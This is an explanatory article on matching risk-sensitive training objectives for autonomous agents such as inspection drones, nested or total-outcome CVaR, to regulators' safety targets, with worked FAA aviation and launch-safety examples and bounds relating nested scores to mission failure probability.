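# Matching an agent's risk objective to safety targets stated per mission or per hour

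## Safety targets, risk objectives and why they can fail to match

Delivery drones, driverless cars and automated trading programs make long chains of decisions with uncertain results. To limit the danger from such a system, a regulator often caps the probability of a serious failure over some span of operation, such as a mission, a flight or an hour. The engineers who build the system choose an objective, a formula for scoring behaviour, and have a computer search for behaviour that scores well. If they want caution, they pick an objective that gives bad outcomes extra weight, and they can apply that weight once to the whole mission or again at every step. This choice affects how easily the regulator's probability can be worked out from the system's score, and sometimes whether it can be worked out at all.

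### An agent, its policy and its total outcome

A Markov decision process is the usual model of step-by-step action under uncertainty. In the standard description, given in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022), the agent observes the current state at each step and picks an action, which brings a reward or a cost. The agent then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. For a drone that inspects power lines, the state might include its position, its battery charge and the wind. The actions might be to carry on, detour or land, and the costs might be energy use, delay and damage.

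A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) distinguishes policies that can depend on the whole history of the mission from Markov policies, which depend only on the current state. A Markov policy needs no memory of earlier states, so it takes less storage and is easier to inspect.

Because the wind varies, a fixed policy leads to a distribution of total outcomes. The total outcome X covers a whole mission, for instance the summed cost c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T over T steps. For safety, the relevant total outcome is often cruder, a failure indicator F that equals 1 if the defined failure happens at any time in the mission and 0 if it does not. The average of F is the mission failure probability, so if a policy crashes the drone on 3 missions in 10,000, the average is 0.0003.

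### Safety cases and numerical targets

In many industries, regulators expect a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A number alone is not usually enough. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* uses a definition from a defence standard that requires "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe". In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and trace the method's spread to cars, healthcare and, since 2024, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They criticise many of the AI safety cases for relying on tests run shortly before release. In the older industries, the case is begun during design and developed alongside the system until it is retired. If they are right, the safety case should also cover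 the choice of training objective, since it is one of the earliest design decisions and shapes the agent's later behaviour.

A safety case need not contain a probability. The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent human. According to a GlobalAutoRegs record of the forum's March session, the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. But "as safe as a competent human" becomes a numerical target once crash rates are compared. Other fields start with a numerical target, such as aviation's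 targets per flight hour. The safety case must then support a claim such as "the mission failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000", which is a claim about the average of F.

### Risk measures and CVaR

An agent that minimises average cost is indifferent between a policy that costs 10 on every mission and one that costs nothing on 99 missions and 1,000 on the hundredth, because both average 10. Engineers who care about the difference replace the average with a risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of costs into one number, usually by giving high costs extra weight.

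The most common choice in this field is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. CVaR at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes. If the possible costs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally likely, the average is 5.5. The worst 20% are 9 and 10, so CVaR at level 20% is 9.5. At level 10% it is the worst case, 10, and at level 100% it is the overall average, 5.5. CVaR is also called average value at risk or expected shortfall. Some papers write the level as 1−α, so "95%" in one paper is "5%" in another.

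The worst share α of outcomes can end partway through one of them. At level 25%, the tail holds the 10, the 9 and half of the 8, so its average is 9.2. Averaging everything at or beyond the cutoff, here 8, 9 and 10, gives 9 instead. Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026) point out in *Distributional Deep Hedging*, a paper on training neural networks to offset financial risk, that this simpler average differs from CVaR whenever the cutoff value carries too much probability to fit entirely in the tail. With failure indicators, the gap is large if, say, 1% of missions fail and α is 5%. The worst 5% of missions then consist of the failures and four times as many successes, so CVaR is 0.2. The cutoff is 0, so the simpler average includes every mission and equals 0.01.

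A formula in Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, handles all these cases:

CVaR_α(X) = min over t of { t + E[max(X − t, 0)] / α }

Here E means the average and t serves as the cutoff. For the ten costs at level 20%, setting t = 8 gives 8 + 0.3/0.2 = 9.5. Shapiro and Li also prove that an arbitrarily small probability of a large enough cost can move CVaR by any amount, whereas it barely moves a quantile (the cutoff alone). This is useful for safety work because CVaR reflects how large a disaster is, not just whether it exceeds a threshold. It can also make CVaR hard to estimate, because a modest number of test runs may contain no disaster at all.

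CVaR is a coherent risk measure, which means it meets four conditions: a cost that is higher in every case never scores lower, a sure extra cost raises the score by exactly that amount, doubling all costs doubles the score, and two costs together never score more than the sum of their separate scores. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2012) restates a theorem that every coherent risk measure equals the highest average cost over some set of probability models. For CVaR at 20%, the set contains every model that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than five. The worst such model gives 9 and 10 a probability of one half each, so the average is again 9.5.

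### Two ways to apply a risk measure over time

A total-outcome objective applies the risk measure once, to the whole mission. A nested objective applies one at every step, to the risk-adjusted value of the next step:

Total-outcome objective: ρ(X)

Nested objective: ρ₁(ρ₂(…ρ_T(X)…))

The nested formula works from the inside out. For each situation the agent might be in before the last step, ρ_T reduces the remaining uncertainty to one number. The measure before it takes those numbers as costs and reduces them to one number for each situation a step earlier, and so on back to the start.

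CVaR of the total cost and nested CVaR differ even on a tiny problem. Rigter's example has no decisions, only two fair coin flips that lead to four equally likely outcomes, and the two most costly outcomes cost 4 and 2. The 50% CVaR of the total cost is the average of those two, which is 3. Nested CVaR applies the 50% level at each step, so it counts only the worse result of each flip and gives 4. Taking the worst half twice leaves the worst quarter of missions, even though the stated level is 50%.

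Engineers have a good reason to like the nested form all the same: they can solve it backwards. The method is Richard Bellman's, and its usual name is dynamic programming. Write V(t, s) for the best achievable score from state s at step t onwards, and let V(T+1, s) be whatever closing cost applies in s. Then, for each earlier step,

V(t, s) = min over actions a of ρ_t( c(s, a, s′) + V(t+1, s′) )

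where s′ is the random next state. The computer fills in the last step for every state, then the one before, and reads off the best action as it goes. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps this takes 100 small calculations, while the number of Markov policies to compare one by one is 2⁵⁰, about a thousand million million. Bäuerle and Glauner prove, under fairly mild conditions, that the recursion finds an optimal policy for the nested objective and that this policy needs only the current state.

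CVaR of the total cost has no such recursion on the ordinary state. Whether a further cost of 5 puts the mission among the worst 20% depends on how much the agent has already spent, which the ordinary state may not record. Cherrat and colleagues find that, of the risk preferences they study, only the plain average and the entropic measure, (1/γ) log E[exp(γX)], allow the recursion. A larger γ means more caution. For CVaR, the agent needs an augmented state that adds a running record, such as cost so far, to the ordinary state, and this makes the problem larger. Applying CVaR step by step avoids that growth but optimises a different quantity from the CVaR of the total cost.

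The quantity is also harder to interpret. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, name interpretability as the main attraction of total-outcome measures and call nested ones "typically hard to interpret". Iancu and colleagues say that even if every step uses the same familiar measure, the composed result bears no immediate relation to it. These criticisms are a little unfair, because Bäuerle and Glauner show that, for coherent measures, a nested score is the worst average cost against an opponent who may choose new probabilities at every step, within limits. The score therefore has a definite meaning, but it is not a frequency of anything over missions.

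### Time consistency

The second argument for nesting is time consistency. An objective is time consistent if a plan judged best at the start is still judged best when its later steps arrive. Iancu and colleagues adapt an example in which this fails. A process moves up or down twice. A random cost X is 100 if the two moves differ and 0 if they match. The probability of an up move is the same at both steps, but nobody knows whether it is 0.4 or 0.6, so the risk measure takes the higher of the two average costs. The alternative is a sure cost of 50.

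At the start, the two moves differ with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 under either model, so X scores 48 and the agent prefers it to the sure 50. After an up move, the worse model is the one in which down has probability 0.6, and X scores 60. After a down move, the worse model is the one in which up has probability 0.6, and X again scores 60. The agent therefore prefers the sure 50 after either first move, and it could have foreseen this before the mission began. If switching adds 1 to the score, an agent that follows its latest preference ends up with a certain 51 when it could have had a certain 50.

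The nested objective removes the reversal. It values X at 60 in both states at time 1, and therefore at 60 at the start, so it ranks the sure cost first throughout. But no single model in the set gives X an average cost of 60. If a cost of 100 means mission failure, the mission failure probability is 0.48 under every model in the set. The nested figure of 0.60 is the highest failure probability given the first move. That would be useful to a supervisor checking the mission at time 1, but it would mislead an auditor who has to sign a statement about whole missions.

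A risk objective cannot in general have both properties. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) restates the theorem that, under standard conditions, a time-consistent risk measure must have the recursive form. Shapiro and Li add that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of the cost, only the average and the worst case can be written both as a single measure of the total outcome and as a nest of measures of the same kind. The entropic measure can also be written both ways, but it is not coherent, because doubling all costs does not double its value. They also note that consistency depends on the criterion used to judge the later steps, and for a wide class of policies they construct criteria under which the policy stays optimal.

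The mission failure probability is an average, so an agent that only minimizes it avoids this conflict. Few agents have only that aim, because a drone is safest when it never takes off. The conflict can return when the agent must also save energy or time while keeping its failure probability under a cap.

### Precommitment and the auditor's question

When recalculating a total-outcome objective partway through would change the plan, one remedy is precommitment, which means keeping the plan chosen at the start. The idea goes back to Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, and He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, restate his three types of planner. In the two-move example, the precommitter chooses X at the start and keeps it. The naive planner chooses X, recalculates after one move and switches. The sophisticated planner foresees the switch but cannot bind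 itself to X, so it takes the sure 50 at once. He and Zhou doubt that anyone can say which type is best, because there is no agreed criterion for comparing them.

People find precommitment hard. *Time Consistent Behavior Portfolio Policy for Dynamic Mean-Variance Formulation* (2014) quotes Strotz, whose planner has to bind himself "irrevocably or by contriving a penalty for his future self". A drone can run the policy stored in its memory, so this remedy is more practical for a drone than for a saver or a dieter, as long as the drone doesn't also have a planner that recalculates in flight.

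An auditor has a target of one failure in 10,000 missions and a score from the agent's designers. If the score is CVaR at 5% of the failure indicator over whole missions, it equals p/0.05 for any failure probability p below 5%, so a score of 0.002 means that p is 0.0001, exactly on target. If the designers instead used a nested score, which applies CVaR at 5% afresh at every step, this conversion does not recover p in general. Many nested scores also mix energy, delay and damage, so failure is only one component of them. This leaves open what the auditor can infer from such a score about the chance that a mission fails.

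## Turning a regulator's target into a formula

The target has to be exact before the auditor can compare any score with it, because the same agent can pass under one reading of a target and fail under another. A cap of one failure in 10,000 missions translates directly into the formula E[F] ≤ 0.0001, where F is the failure indicator. Many targets take more work to formalize, because a regulator may count failures per flight hour, average them over a whole fleet, or add a limit that applies only after something has gone wrong.

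An auditor who wants a formula has to settle four things:

1. The failure event. Two people who look at the same flight log should agree on whether F is 0 or 1.
2. The unit of exposure, which may be an hour, a flight, a mission or a demand. A demand is an occasion on which a protective device has to work, such as the moment when a drone's parachute must open.
3. The population behind the average. It could be every flight by every aircraft of one type, or only landings in fog.
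4. Any conditional limit, which caps the risk once the system has reached a particular state, for instance flying with a broken sensor.

The US rules for large aircraft are a good example to work through because they deal with all four, and the regulator has explained where most of the numbers come from.

### One in a billion per flight hour

Manufacturers of large aircraft must show the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that their systems are safe enough. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an FAA advisory circular, describes one acceptable way to do so. The permitted probability of a failure condition falls as its consequences get worse. A catastrophic condition, which would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The limit is on the order of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition, which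 might kill or seriously injure a small number of passengers, and 10⁻⁵ for a major one, which might cause injuries or add significantly to the crew's workload. Because these limits are approximate, the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the stated one for the two worst classes, so 3 × 10⁻⁹ can pass for a catastrophic condition.

The limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to crashes overall. It dates from the 1960s, when British regulators certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. That gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard to check this total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

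An auditor who borrows the figure for a drone therefore has to check what F covers. If F equals 1 for any crash that the drone's systems cause, the comparable limit is nearer to 10⁻⁷ per hour, and 10⁻⁹ would be a hundred times stricter than the original reasoning implies. Conversely, a designer who split the same hazards into 1,000 separate conditions could meet 10⁻⁹ for each and still have a total of 10⁻⁶.

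There are other reasons to be careful about borrowing the 10⁻⁹ figure. The FAA does not accept a low failure probability as sufficient evidence of safety, and it allows no single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable. It also distinguishes failures, in which a part stops working as intended, from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. It handles design errors mainly through controls on the development process, and it does not currently consider it feasible to assign numerical probabilities to mistakes by pilots or maintenance staff. A trained policy that steers a healthy drone into a power line looks more like a design error than a broken part. A regulator can still cap the probability of such events, because they can be counted like any others, but the reasoning behind 10⁻⁹ did not cover them.

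### From hours to missions

The FAA defines average probability per flight hour as a ratio. The manufacturer predicts how many times the failure condition will occur over the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type, and divides by the total hours they will fly. In practice, the manufacturer usually takes the probability of the failure on a typical flight of average length and divides it by that length. For a failure that can happen at most once per flight, and with T for the length of a flight in hours, both versions come to

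average probability per flight hour = E[F] / E[T]

where the averages run over all the fleet's flights.

Multiplying an hourly failure rate by the average mission length converts it back to an approximate mission failure probability. A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and an average mission of 10 hours give about 10⁻⁶. If the rate is constant, the exact value is 1 − exp(−10⁻⁶), which is smaller by about one part in two million. Multiplication is inaccurate only for large risks. At 0.1 per hour over 10 hours, it gives a failure probability of 100%, while the exact probability is 63%.

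A calculation based on the average flight can also misstate the fleet's risk. The FAA gives the example of a fluid leak that becomes critical only on flights longer than average. Suppose the average flight lasts 5 hours, the fluid runs out after 8, and one flight in ten lasts longer than 8 hours. The calculated risk from the leak on a 5-hour flight is zero, although a leak could become critical on a tenth of flights. In such cases, the FAA asks for a better model of the average flight. For aircraft that will fly long routes far from a diversion airport, it tells manufacturers to assume the maximum flight time with the longest diversion.

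Hourly targets have a further weakness when an agent can influence how long it flies. Suppose a drone makes one-hour deliveries, each with a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶. If it circles over an empty field for an hour after each delivery, at negligible risk, its hourly failure rate falls to 10⁻⁶, but it delivers nothing more and crashes just as often per delivery. A designer who trains an agent to reduce failures per hour may get this behaviour, whereas the extra hour would not help the agent meet a target per mission.

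### Risks that belong to one part of the flight

Some failures can happen only at a particular moment, such as landing. If a landing failure has probability 5 × 10⁻⁷, dividing by the length of the flight gives 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for a 10-hour flight and 10⁻⁶ per hour for a half-hour one, although the landing is equally dangerous in both.

The FAA requires manufacturers to apply the limit for such a risk per flight, then convert it to an hourly figure by dividing by one hour rather than by the flight's length. The landing failure therefore counts as 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour on both flights, and the limit on a landing does not depend on how long the flight is. If the failure is hazardous, the limit is 10⁻⁷. The long-haul aircraft would meet that limit under plain division but fails under the FAA's rule, even with the allowance of a factor of three. For the half-hour flight, the rule is more lenient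 than plain division, which would have given 10⁻⁶.

This rule suits a drone that takes off, inspects a pylon and lands within twenty minutes. Much of the danger may lie in the first and last minute, so the auditor would want a separate indicator for each phase, with a limit such as E[F_landing] ≤ 10⁻⁷ per flight.

Weather raises the same issue. Suppose an automatic landing system fails once in a million landings in thick fog, and fog affects one landing in a hundred. The risk is 10⁻⁶ per landing in fog, but 10⁻⁸ when averaged over all landings. If the manufacturer designed the aircraft to land in thick fog, the FAA normally expects it to set the probability of fog to 1, so the 10⁻⁶ figure applies. For some other conditions, the manufacturer may factor in how rare they are. For example, the FAA accepts, without further justification, a probability of 10⁻² per flight for a crosswind above 20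 knots at takeoff or landing.

No general principle determines which conditions belong in the average. The FAA has chosen them case by case, and the regulator of a new kind of agent would have to do the same. In the formula, the choice is between E[F] and E[F | fog], where the bar means "given". Both are called "probability of failure on landing", but they can differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Hidden failures and conditional limits

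In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a valve controlling a thrust reverser, which slows an aircraft after touchdown by redirecting engine thrust. A short circuit then combined with the contamination to deploy the reverser in flight, and 223 people died.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a proposal for new rules, cites this accident and distinguishes two kinds of risk. Average risk is the risk on a typical flight, across all aircraft of a model. Specific risk is the risk on a given flight because of a condition that exists on that flight, such as a hidden failure. If h stands for such a condition, the specific risk is the conditional probability P(F = 1 | h). The two are linked by

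E[F] = sum over h of P(h) × P(F = 1 | h)

where the sum covers every condition the aircraft might be in, including the one in which nothing is wrong.

By the formula, a cap on the total failure probability guarantees little in a rare state. If the mission failure probability is capped at 1 in 10,000, and a drone loses its main sensor on 1 mission in 1,000, up to 10% of the missions with a lost sensor could end in failure without exceeding the cap. Capping the conditional probabilities gives a much stronger guarantee. If every mission falls under exactly one condition h, and the failure probability is at most c under each condition, then the total is also at most c.

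The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final version of the rule, imposes conditional limits on top of the total. They cover catastrophes caused by two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that adding further protection, such as a monitor that would reveal the hidden failure, is impractical. Given any single hidden failure, the remaining probability of catastrophe must then be "remote", which the FAA puts on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure (one that is apparent when it happens) must also have a total probability of at most 1/1000.

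For a single pair of failures, let q be the probability that the hidden failure is present and r the hourly risk that remains once it is. The design must then satisfy three conditions, where the limits on r and on the product are again orders of magnitude:

q ≤ 10⁻³, r ≤ 10⁻⁵ and q × r ≤ 10⁻⁹

The manufacturer calculates q by multiplying the part's failure rate by the longest time between checks. A part that fails once in a million hours and is checked every 1,000 hours has q = 1/1000, so r can be at most about 10⁻⁶ per hour if the product is to stay within 10⁻⁹. If r is 10⁻⁵ instead, q must be no more than 1/10,000. The 10⁻⁶ follows from the limit on the total, though it is easily mistaken for the conditional limit. The conditional limit is 10⁻⁵, and it becomes the stricter of the two when q is below 1/10,000. With q at one in a million, the limit on the total alone would allow an r of 10⁻³,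 which is a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe every hour once the hidden failure is present.

The FAA gives an example of a design that meets the limit on total risk but still breaks the rule. It has seven combinations of failures that would each be catastrophic. On a 2.5-hour flight, their probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, just inside the limit. But if one hidden failure is present, which has probability 10⁻⁵, either of two active failures would be fatal. Their rates are 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the remaining risk is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, three times the conditional limit. Together, these combinations add only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour to the total, so someone who looked only at the total would see little reason to fix them. Another hidden failure in the same design has a probability of 4/1000, which exceeds the other limit.

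The numbers come mostly from existing practice. In its 2022 proposal, the FAA explains that 10⁻⁵ per hour matches the reliability of components that manufacturers already use in such systems, and that a stricter limit could have forced them to redesign systems with acceptable safety records. The working group behind the recommendation also found in safety data that hidden failures very rarely had a probability above 1/1000 between inspections. The group wanted the limit to read "on the order of" 1/1000. The FAA and its Canadian counterpart dissented because they wanted a clear cap, which the final rule has. Relying on existing practice is sensible for aircraft with decades of service. An inspection drone with a newly trained policy has no such record, so its regulator would need another way to choose the limits.

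Conditional limits can work even when nobody knows how often the state occurs. The FAA considers it impractical to put a numerical probability on a jammed flight control, so it exempts jams from the rules on average risk. The manufacturer must instead assume the jam has happened and show that any further failures that could prevent a safe landing have a combined probability of 1/1000 or less. A drone regulator could treat deliberate jamming of satellite navigation the same way, since its frequency depends on other people's intentions. A total target would require a guess at P(h), and the guess might determine the result.

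A limit on P(F = 1 | h) is a good reason to use a nested objective, which reassesses the remaining risk in every state. A plain average over missions gives little weight to h when h is rare, even though the limit still applies. However, a nested score is not necessarily equal to any of these conditional probabilities, and an agent that must meet both a total and a conditional limit needs a way to keep to both when it replans.

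### Rocket launches and the size of the harm

The launch rules limit average harm directly, whereas the aircraft rules sort failures into classes of severity and then count them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, an operator may launch a rocket only if the expected number of public casualties, E[C], is at most 10⁻⁴ per launch, where C is the number of people killed or seriously injured. People in aircraft and workers at neighbouring sites fall under separate limits. Each member of the public must also face a probability of casualty of at most 10⁻⁶ per launch, which stops an operator from concentrating the permitted risk on one household near the launch site.

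Like any plain average, this one treats one accident with 100 casualties per million launches the same as one casualty per 10,000 launches. The rules therefore also require operators to protect the public against high-consequence events. An operator can do so with a system that aborts the flight, with sufficient demonstrated reliability, or by meeting a conditional limit. According to the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), the conditional limit applies to every reasonably foreseeable way the vehicle could fail, in any significant period of flight. Given that failure, the expected number of casualties may be at most 10⁻³.

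Suppose one kind of guidance failure has a probability of 10⁻⁵ and would injure one person on average. It adds 10⁻⁵ to the expected casualties, a tenth of the total the rules allow. But if the failure occurs, the expected number of casualties is 1, which is a thousand times the conditional limit. The operator would have to rely on an abort system or on demonstrated reliability instead.

This limit is the closest of these to CVaR. If a rocket could fail in only one way and could hurt people only by failing, the expected casualties given failure would equal the CVaR of C, with α set to the probability of failure. With several kinds of failure, the two measures differ because the FAA groups bad launches by cause and limits each group, while CVaR averages over the worst share of launches regardless of cause. A very harmful but very rare failure can therefore have little effect on CVaR at 5% and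 still exceed the FAA's limit.

The main limits look like this side by side:

| Limit | Quantity averaged | Unit | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure condition: order of 10⁻⁹ | Failure indicator | Flight hour | On average over the fleet |
| Catastrophe after a hidden failure: order of 10⁻⁵ | Failure indicator | Flight hour | Given one hidden failure |
| Public casualties: 10⁻⁴ | Number of casualties | Launch | On average over possible outcomes |
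| Harm to one member of the public: 10⁻⁶ | Casualty indicator | Launch | On average over possible outcomes |
| Public casualties after a failure: 10⁻³ | Number of casualties | Failure | Given the kind of failure and period of flight |

Every entry is a plain average of an indicator or a loss, taken either over all flights or only over those in a particular state. None is CVaR or any other average over a worst share of outcomes. The entries all come from one regulator, and other industries may count differently. Still, they suggest that an auditor will usually face a target of the form E[F] or P(F = 1 | h), and that designers who train an agent with CVaR will have to translate the CVaR score into one of these forms.

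For the power-line drone, a regulator who followed the same pattern might write three limits:

E[F] / E[T] ≤ 10⁻⁶ per hour, for all crashes

E[F_landing] ≤ 10⁻⁶ per flight, for crashes on landing

P(F = 1 | one motor lost) ≤ 10⁻²

If missions last two hours on average, the first limit allows a mission failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Confirming this with test flights alone would take millions of hours. If the drone loses a motor on one mission in 10,000, the third limit lets those missions contribute up to 10⁻⁶, half of the total. If it loses a motor on one mission in 1,000, it could just meet the third limit and still have five times the failure probability that the first allows. Its designers would then have to fit more reliable motors or train a policy that fails much less often after losing one.

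## What a nested risk score says about mission failure

Suppose the drone's designers give the auditor the simplest nested score, which applies CVaR at level 5% to the failure indicator at every step and includes no other costs. Even this score can rank two policies in the opposite order to their failure probabilities. It still gives an upper bound on the failure probability, and when the score is small, the bound is low enough to be useful.

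### A direct route and a detour

Suppose the drone can reach a pylon in two ways. The direct route has one dangerous crossing, where the drone fails with probability 4%. The detour avoids the crossing but has a 10% chance of strong wind, in which the drone fails with probability 10%. In calm air the detour is safe. The drone therefore fails on 4% of missions by the direct route and on 1% by the detour.

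On the direct route, all the risk falls in a single step, so the nested score is 0.8, the failure probability divided by 0.05.

The detour's nested score takes two calculations, working backward from the end. Once the drone is in strong wind, it has a 10% probability of failure, so failures fill the worst 5% of outcomes and the risk-adjusted value is 1. In calm air, the value is 0. One step earlier, the recursion treats these two values as the possible outcomes. The value of 1 has a probability of 10%, so it again fills the worst 5%, and the detour's nested score is 1.0. This is the highest possible score, the same as for a route on which the drone always crashes.

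CVaR of the total outcome, at the same 5% level, is 0.8 for the direct route and 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 for the detour. An agent that minimises this CVaR takes the detour, while one that minimises the nested score takes the direct route and fails four times as often. If the regulator's cap is 2%, the agent using the nested score exceeds it, even though the detour would have met it.

The choice makes some sense, because a drone that has met strong wind faces a 10% risk from then on, which a conditional limit might forbid even though a cap on the mission failure probability allows it.

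### Why the timing of information matters

The detour scores badly because its risk comes to light in two stages. In general, if strong wind has probability q and the drone then fails with probability r, the nested score is

min(1, q/α) × min(1, r/α)

The failure probability is q × r, and CVaR of the total outcome is min(1, qr/α). The nested score divides by α at both stages, and a probability of α or more at either stage counts as certain.

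If the designers instead model the detour as a single step, with no wind report between take-off and the outcome, the nested score falls from 1.0 to 0.2, even though the drone flies the same path in the same weather and still fails on 1% of missions. An agent that compares the two routes now takes the detour. The two models may differ only in whether the state includes a wind reading. The reading changes only the score if the policy stays the same, but it may well reduce the real failure probability if the drone can respond to it, for instance by turning back.

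This makes it hard to compare scores from different design teams. Suppose one drone has a 1% chance of meeting strong wind and, if it does, a 1% chance of failing. Its failure probability is 1 in 10,000 and its nested score is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Another drone's only risk is one event with a probability of 0.2%, and its nested score is also 0.04. Under a cap of 1 in 10,000, the first drone just passes, while the second has twenty times the permitted risk.

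### Bounds on the failure probability

Let v be the nested score and p the mission failure probability. The average over the worst 5% of outcomes is never below the overall average, so putting a plain average in place of CVaR at any step cannot raise the score. If we do this at every step, what remains is an average of averages, which equals E[F]. Therefore

p ≤ v

and a score of 0.0001 proves that at most 1 mission in 10,000 fails. The argument works for any one-step risk measure that never falls below the average.

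To bound the score from above, recall that a nested score is the worst average cost against an opponent who may change the probabilities at every step, within limits. With CVaR at 5%, the opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome of a step by up to 20. Over T steps, it can multiply the probability of a complete mission history by up to 20^T, or α^(−T). CVaR of the total outcome at level α^T allows an opponent every change of this size, so it is at least as high as the nested score. For a failure indicator this gives

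v ≤ min(1, p/α^T)

Iancu and colleagues give a more general result that contains this one. If the levels at the T steps are α₁ to α_T, then for any cost that cannot be negative, the nested score is at most

max(1, ε/(α₁ × … × α_T))

times the CVaR of the total cost at level ε, and no smaller factor works for every cost. Setting ε to α^T makes the factor 1. Setting ε to 1 turns the CVaR into the plain average and gives a factor of α^(−T).

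The nested score can therefore overstate the failure probability by a factor of up to 400 over two steps, 8,000 over three and about 10 trillion over ten, so a high score is weak evidence that a drone is dangerous. The drone with two risks of 1% reaches the two-step limit, because its score of 0.04 is 400 times its failure probability of 0.0001.

A low score is much stronger evidence of safety than p ≤ v suggests. If every step uses CVaR at the same level α, and the cost is the undiscounted failure indicator and nothing else, then

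p ≤ 1 − (1 − v)^α

For small scores, the right-hand side is only slightly larger than αv. A score of 0.002 implies a failure probability of at most 0.0001001, so a designer with a cap of 1 in 10,000 needs a score just under 0.002. The cruder bound would require a score of 0.0001, which is twenty times stricter.

The proof works backwards from the end of the mission. Let k = 1/α. We show that 1 − v ≤ (1 − p)^k at every point in the mission, which rearranges to the bound above. At the end, the two sides are equal because v and p are both 0 or both 1. Now suppose the inequality holds at the next step, and let S be the chance of surviving the rest of the mission, judged at that step. S depends on what happens between the current step and the next.

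- One step back, 1 − v is at most the average of S^k over the share α of cases with the lowest S. Let c be the highest S among these cases and a the average of S/c over them. Since S/c is at most 1 there, the average of S^k is at most a × c^k.
- In all other cases S is at least c, so the overall average of S is at least c × (1 − α(1 − a)). Bernoulli's inequality states that (1 − x)^k ≥ 1 − kx for x between 0 and 1. It follows that the k-th power of the overall average is at least c^k × (1 − (1 − a)), which is a × c^k.

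The overall average of S one step back is 1 − p, so the claim holds there too, and repeating the argument shows that it holds at the start. If c is 0, then 1 − v is 0 and there is nothing to prove. If the designers used different levels at different steps, the bound still holds with α set to the largest level.

### A constant hazard over many steps

The gap between the bound and the true failure probability depends on how the risk arrives. Suppose the drone has the same small chance h of failing at each step, and gets no warning. At each step, the opponent raises the hazard from h to h/α, so over T steps

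v = 1 − (1 − h/α)^T and p = 1 − (1 − h)^T

With h = 0.0001 and 100 steps, the failure probability is 0.995%. The nested score is 1 − 0.998^100 = 0.181, while CVaR of the total outcome is 0.00995/0.05 = 0.199. The nested score is lower here, the reverse of the result for the detour.

An auditor who mistakes the nested score for a total-outcome CVaR and multiplies it by 0.05 to get the failure probability gets 0.907%, about a tenth below the true probability. For a 1,000-step mission, the same calculation gives 4.3%, but the true probability is 9.5%.

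| Case | Failure probability | Nested score | CVaR of total outcome | Nested score × 5% | Ceiling from 1 − (1 − v)^α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 4% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4% | 7.7% |
| Detour | 1% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5% | 100% |
| Constant hazard, 100 steps | 0.995% | 0.181 | 0.199 | 0.907% | 0.996% |
| Constant hazard, 1,000 steps | 9.52% | 0.865 | 1.0 | 4.3% | 9.53% |

The ceiling is almost exact for the constant hazard and useless for the detour. If a drone faces a steady, unannounced risk, such as sudden motor failure, its designer loses very little by reporting a nested score. If most of the danger follows a warning, such as a change in the weather or the loss of a sensor, the designer may be unable to use the score to prove that the drone meets the cap, even when it does so comfortably.

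Anyone who can run the recursion can run it again with the policy fixed and a plain average in place of CVaR. This gives p itself, to the extent that the model is accurate, and takes no more computing than the original score.

### Comparing nested and total-outcome CVaR

The managers whom Iancu and colleagues interviewed suspected that nested measures are "overly conservative", because each step adds more caution to a figure that is already cautious. The constant hazard is a counterexample, and Iancu and colleagues had already constructed one with only two steps. In their example, each step has four equally likely results and the level is 75%. With costs of 0 and 1, it becomes a pair of missions:

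- On one mission, failure is certain after two of the four first results and has a probability of one half after the other two. The mission failure probability is 75%. CVaR of the total outcome is 1, but the nested score is only 8/9.
- On the other mission, failure has a probability of 75% after three of the first results and is impossible after the fourth, so the mission failure probability is about 56%. CVaR of the total outcome is 0.75, but the nested score is 1.

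Applying the same measure repeatedly can therefore give a higher or lower score than applying it once. The nested score is higher for the safer mission, as it was with the two routes.

The general result above implies that a designer can keep the nested score from ever exceeding the total-outcome CVaR at level ε by choosing step levels that multiply to at least ε. For ε = 5% and two steps, a level of 22.4% at each step is enough. For 100 steps, each level has to be about 97%, which is barely more cautious than the plain average.

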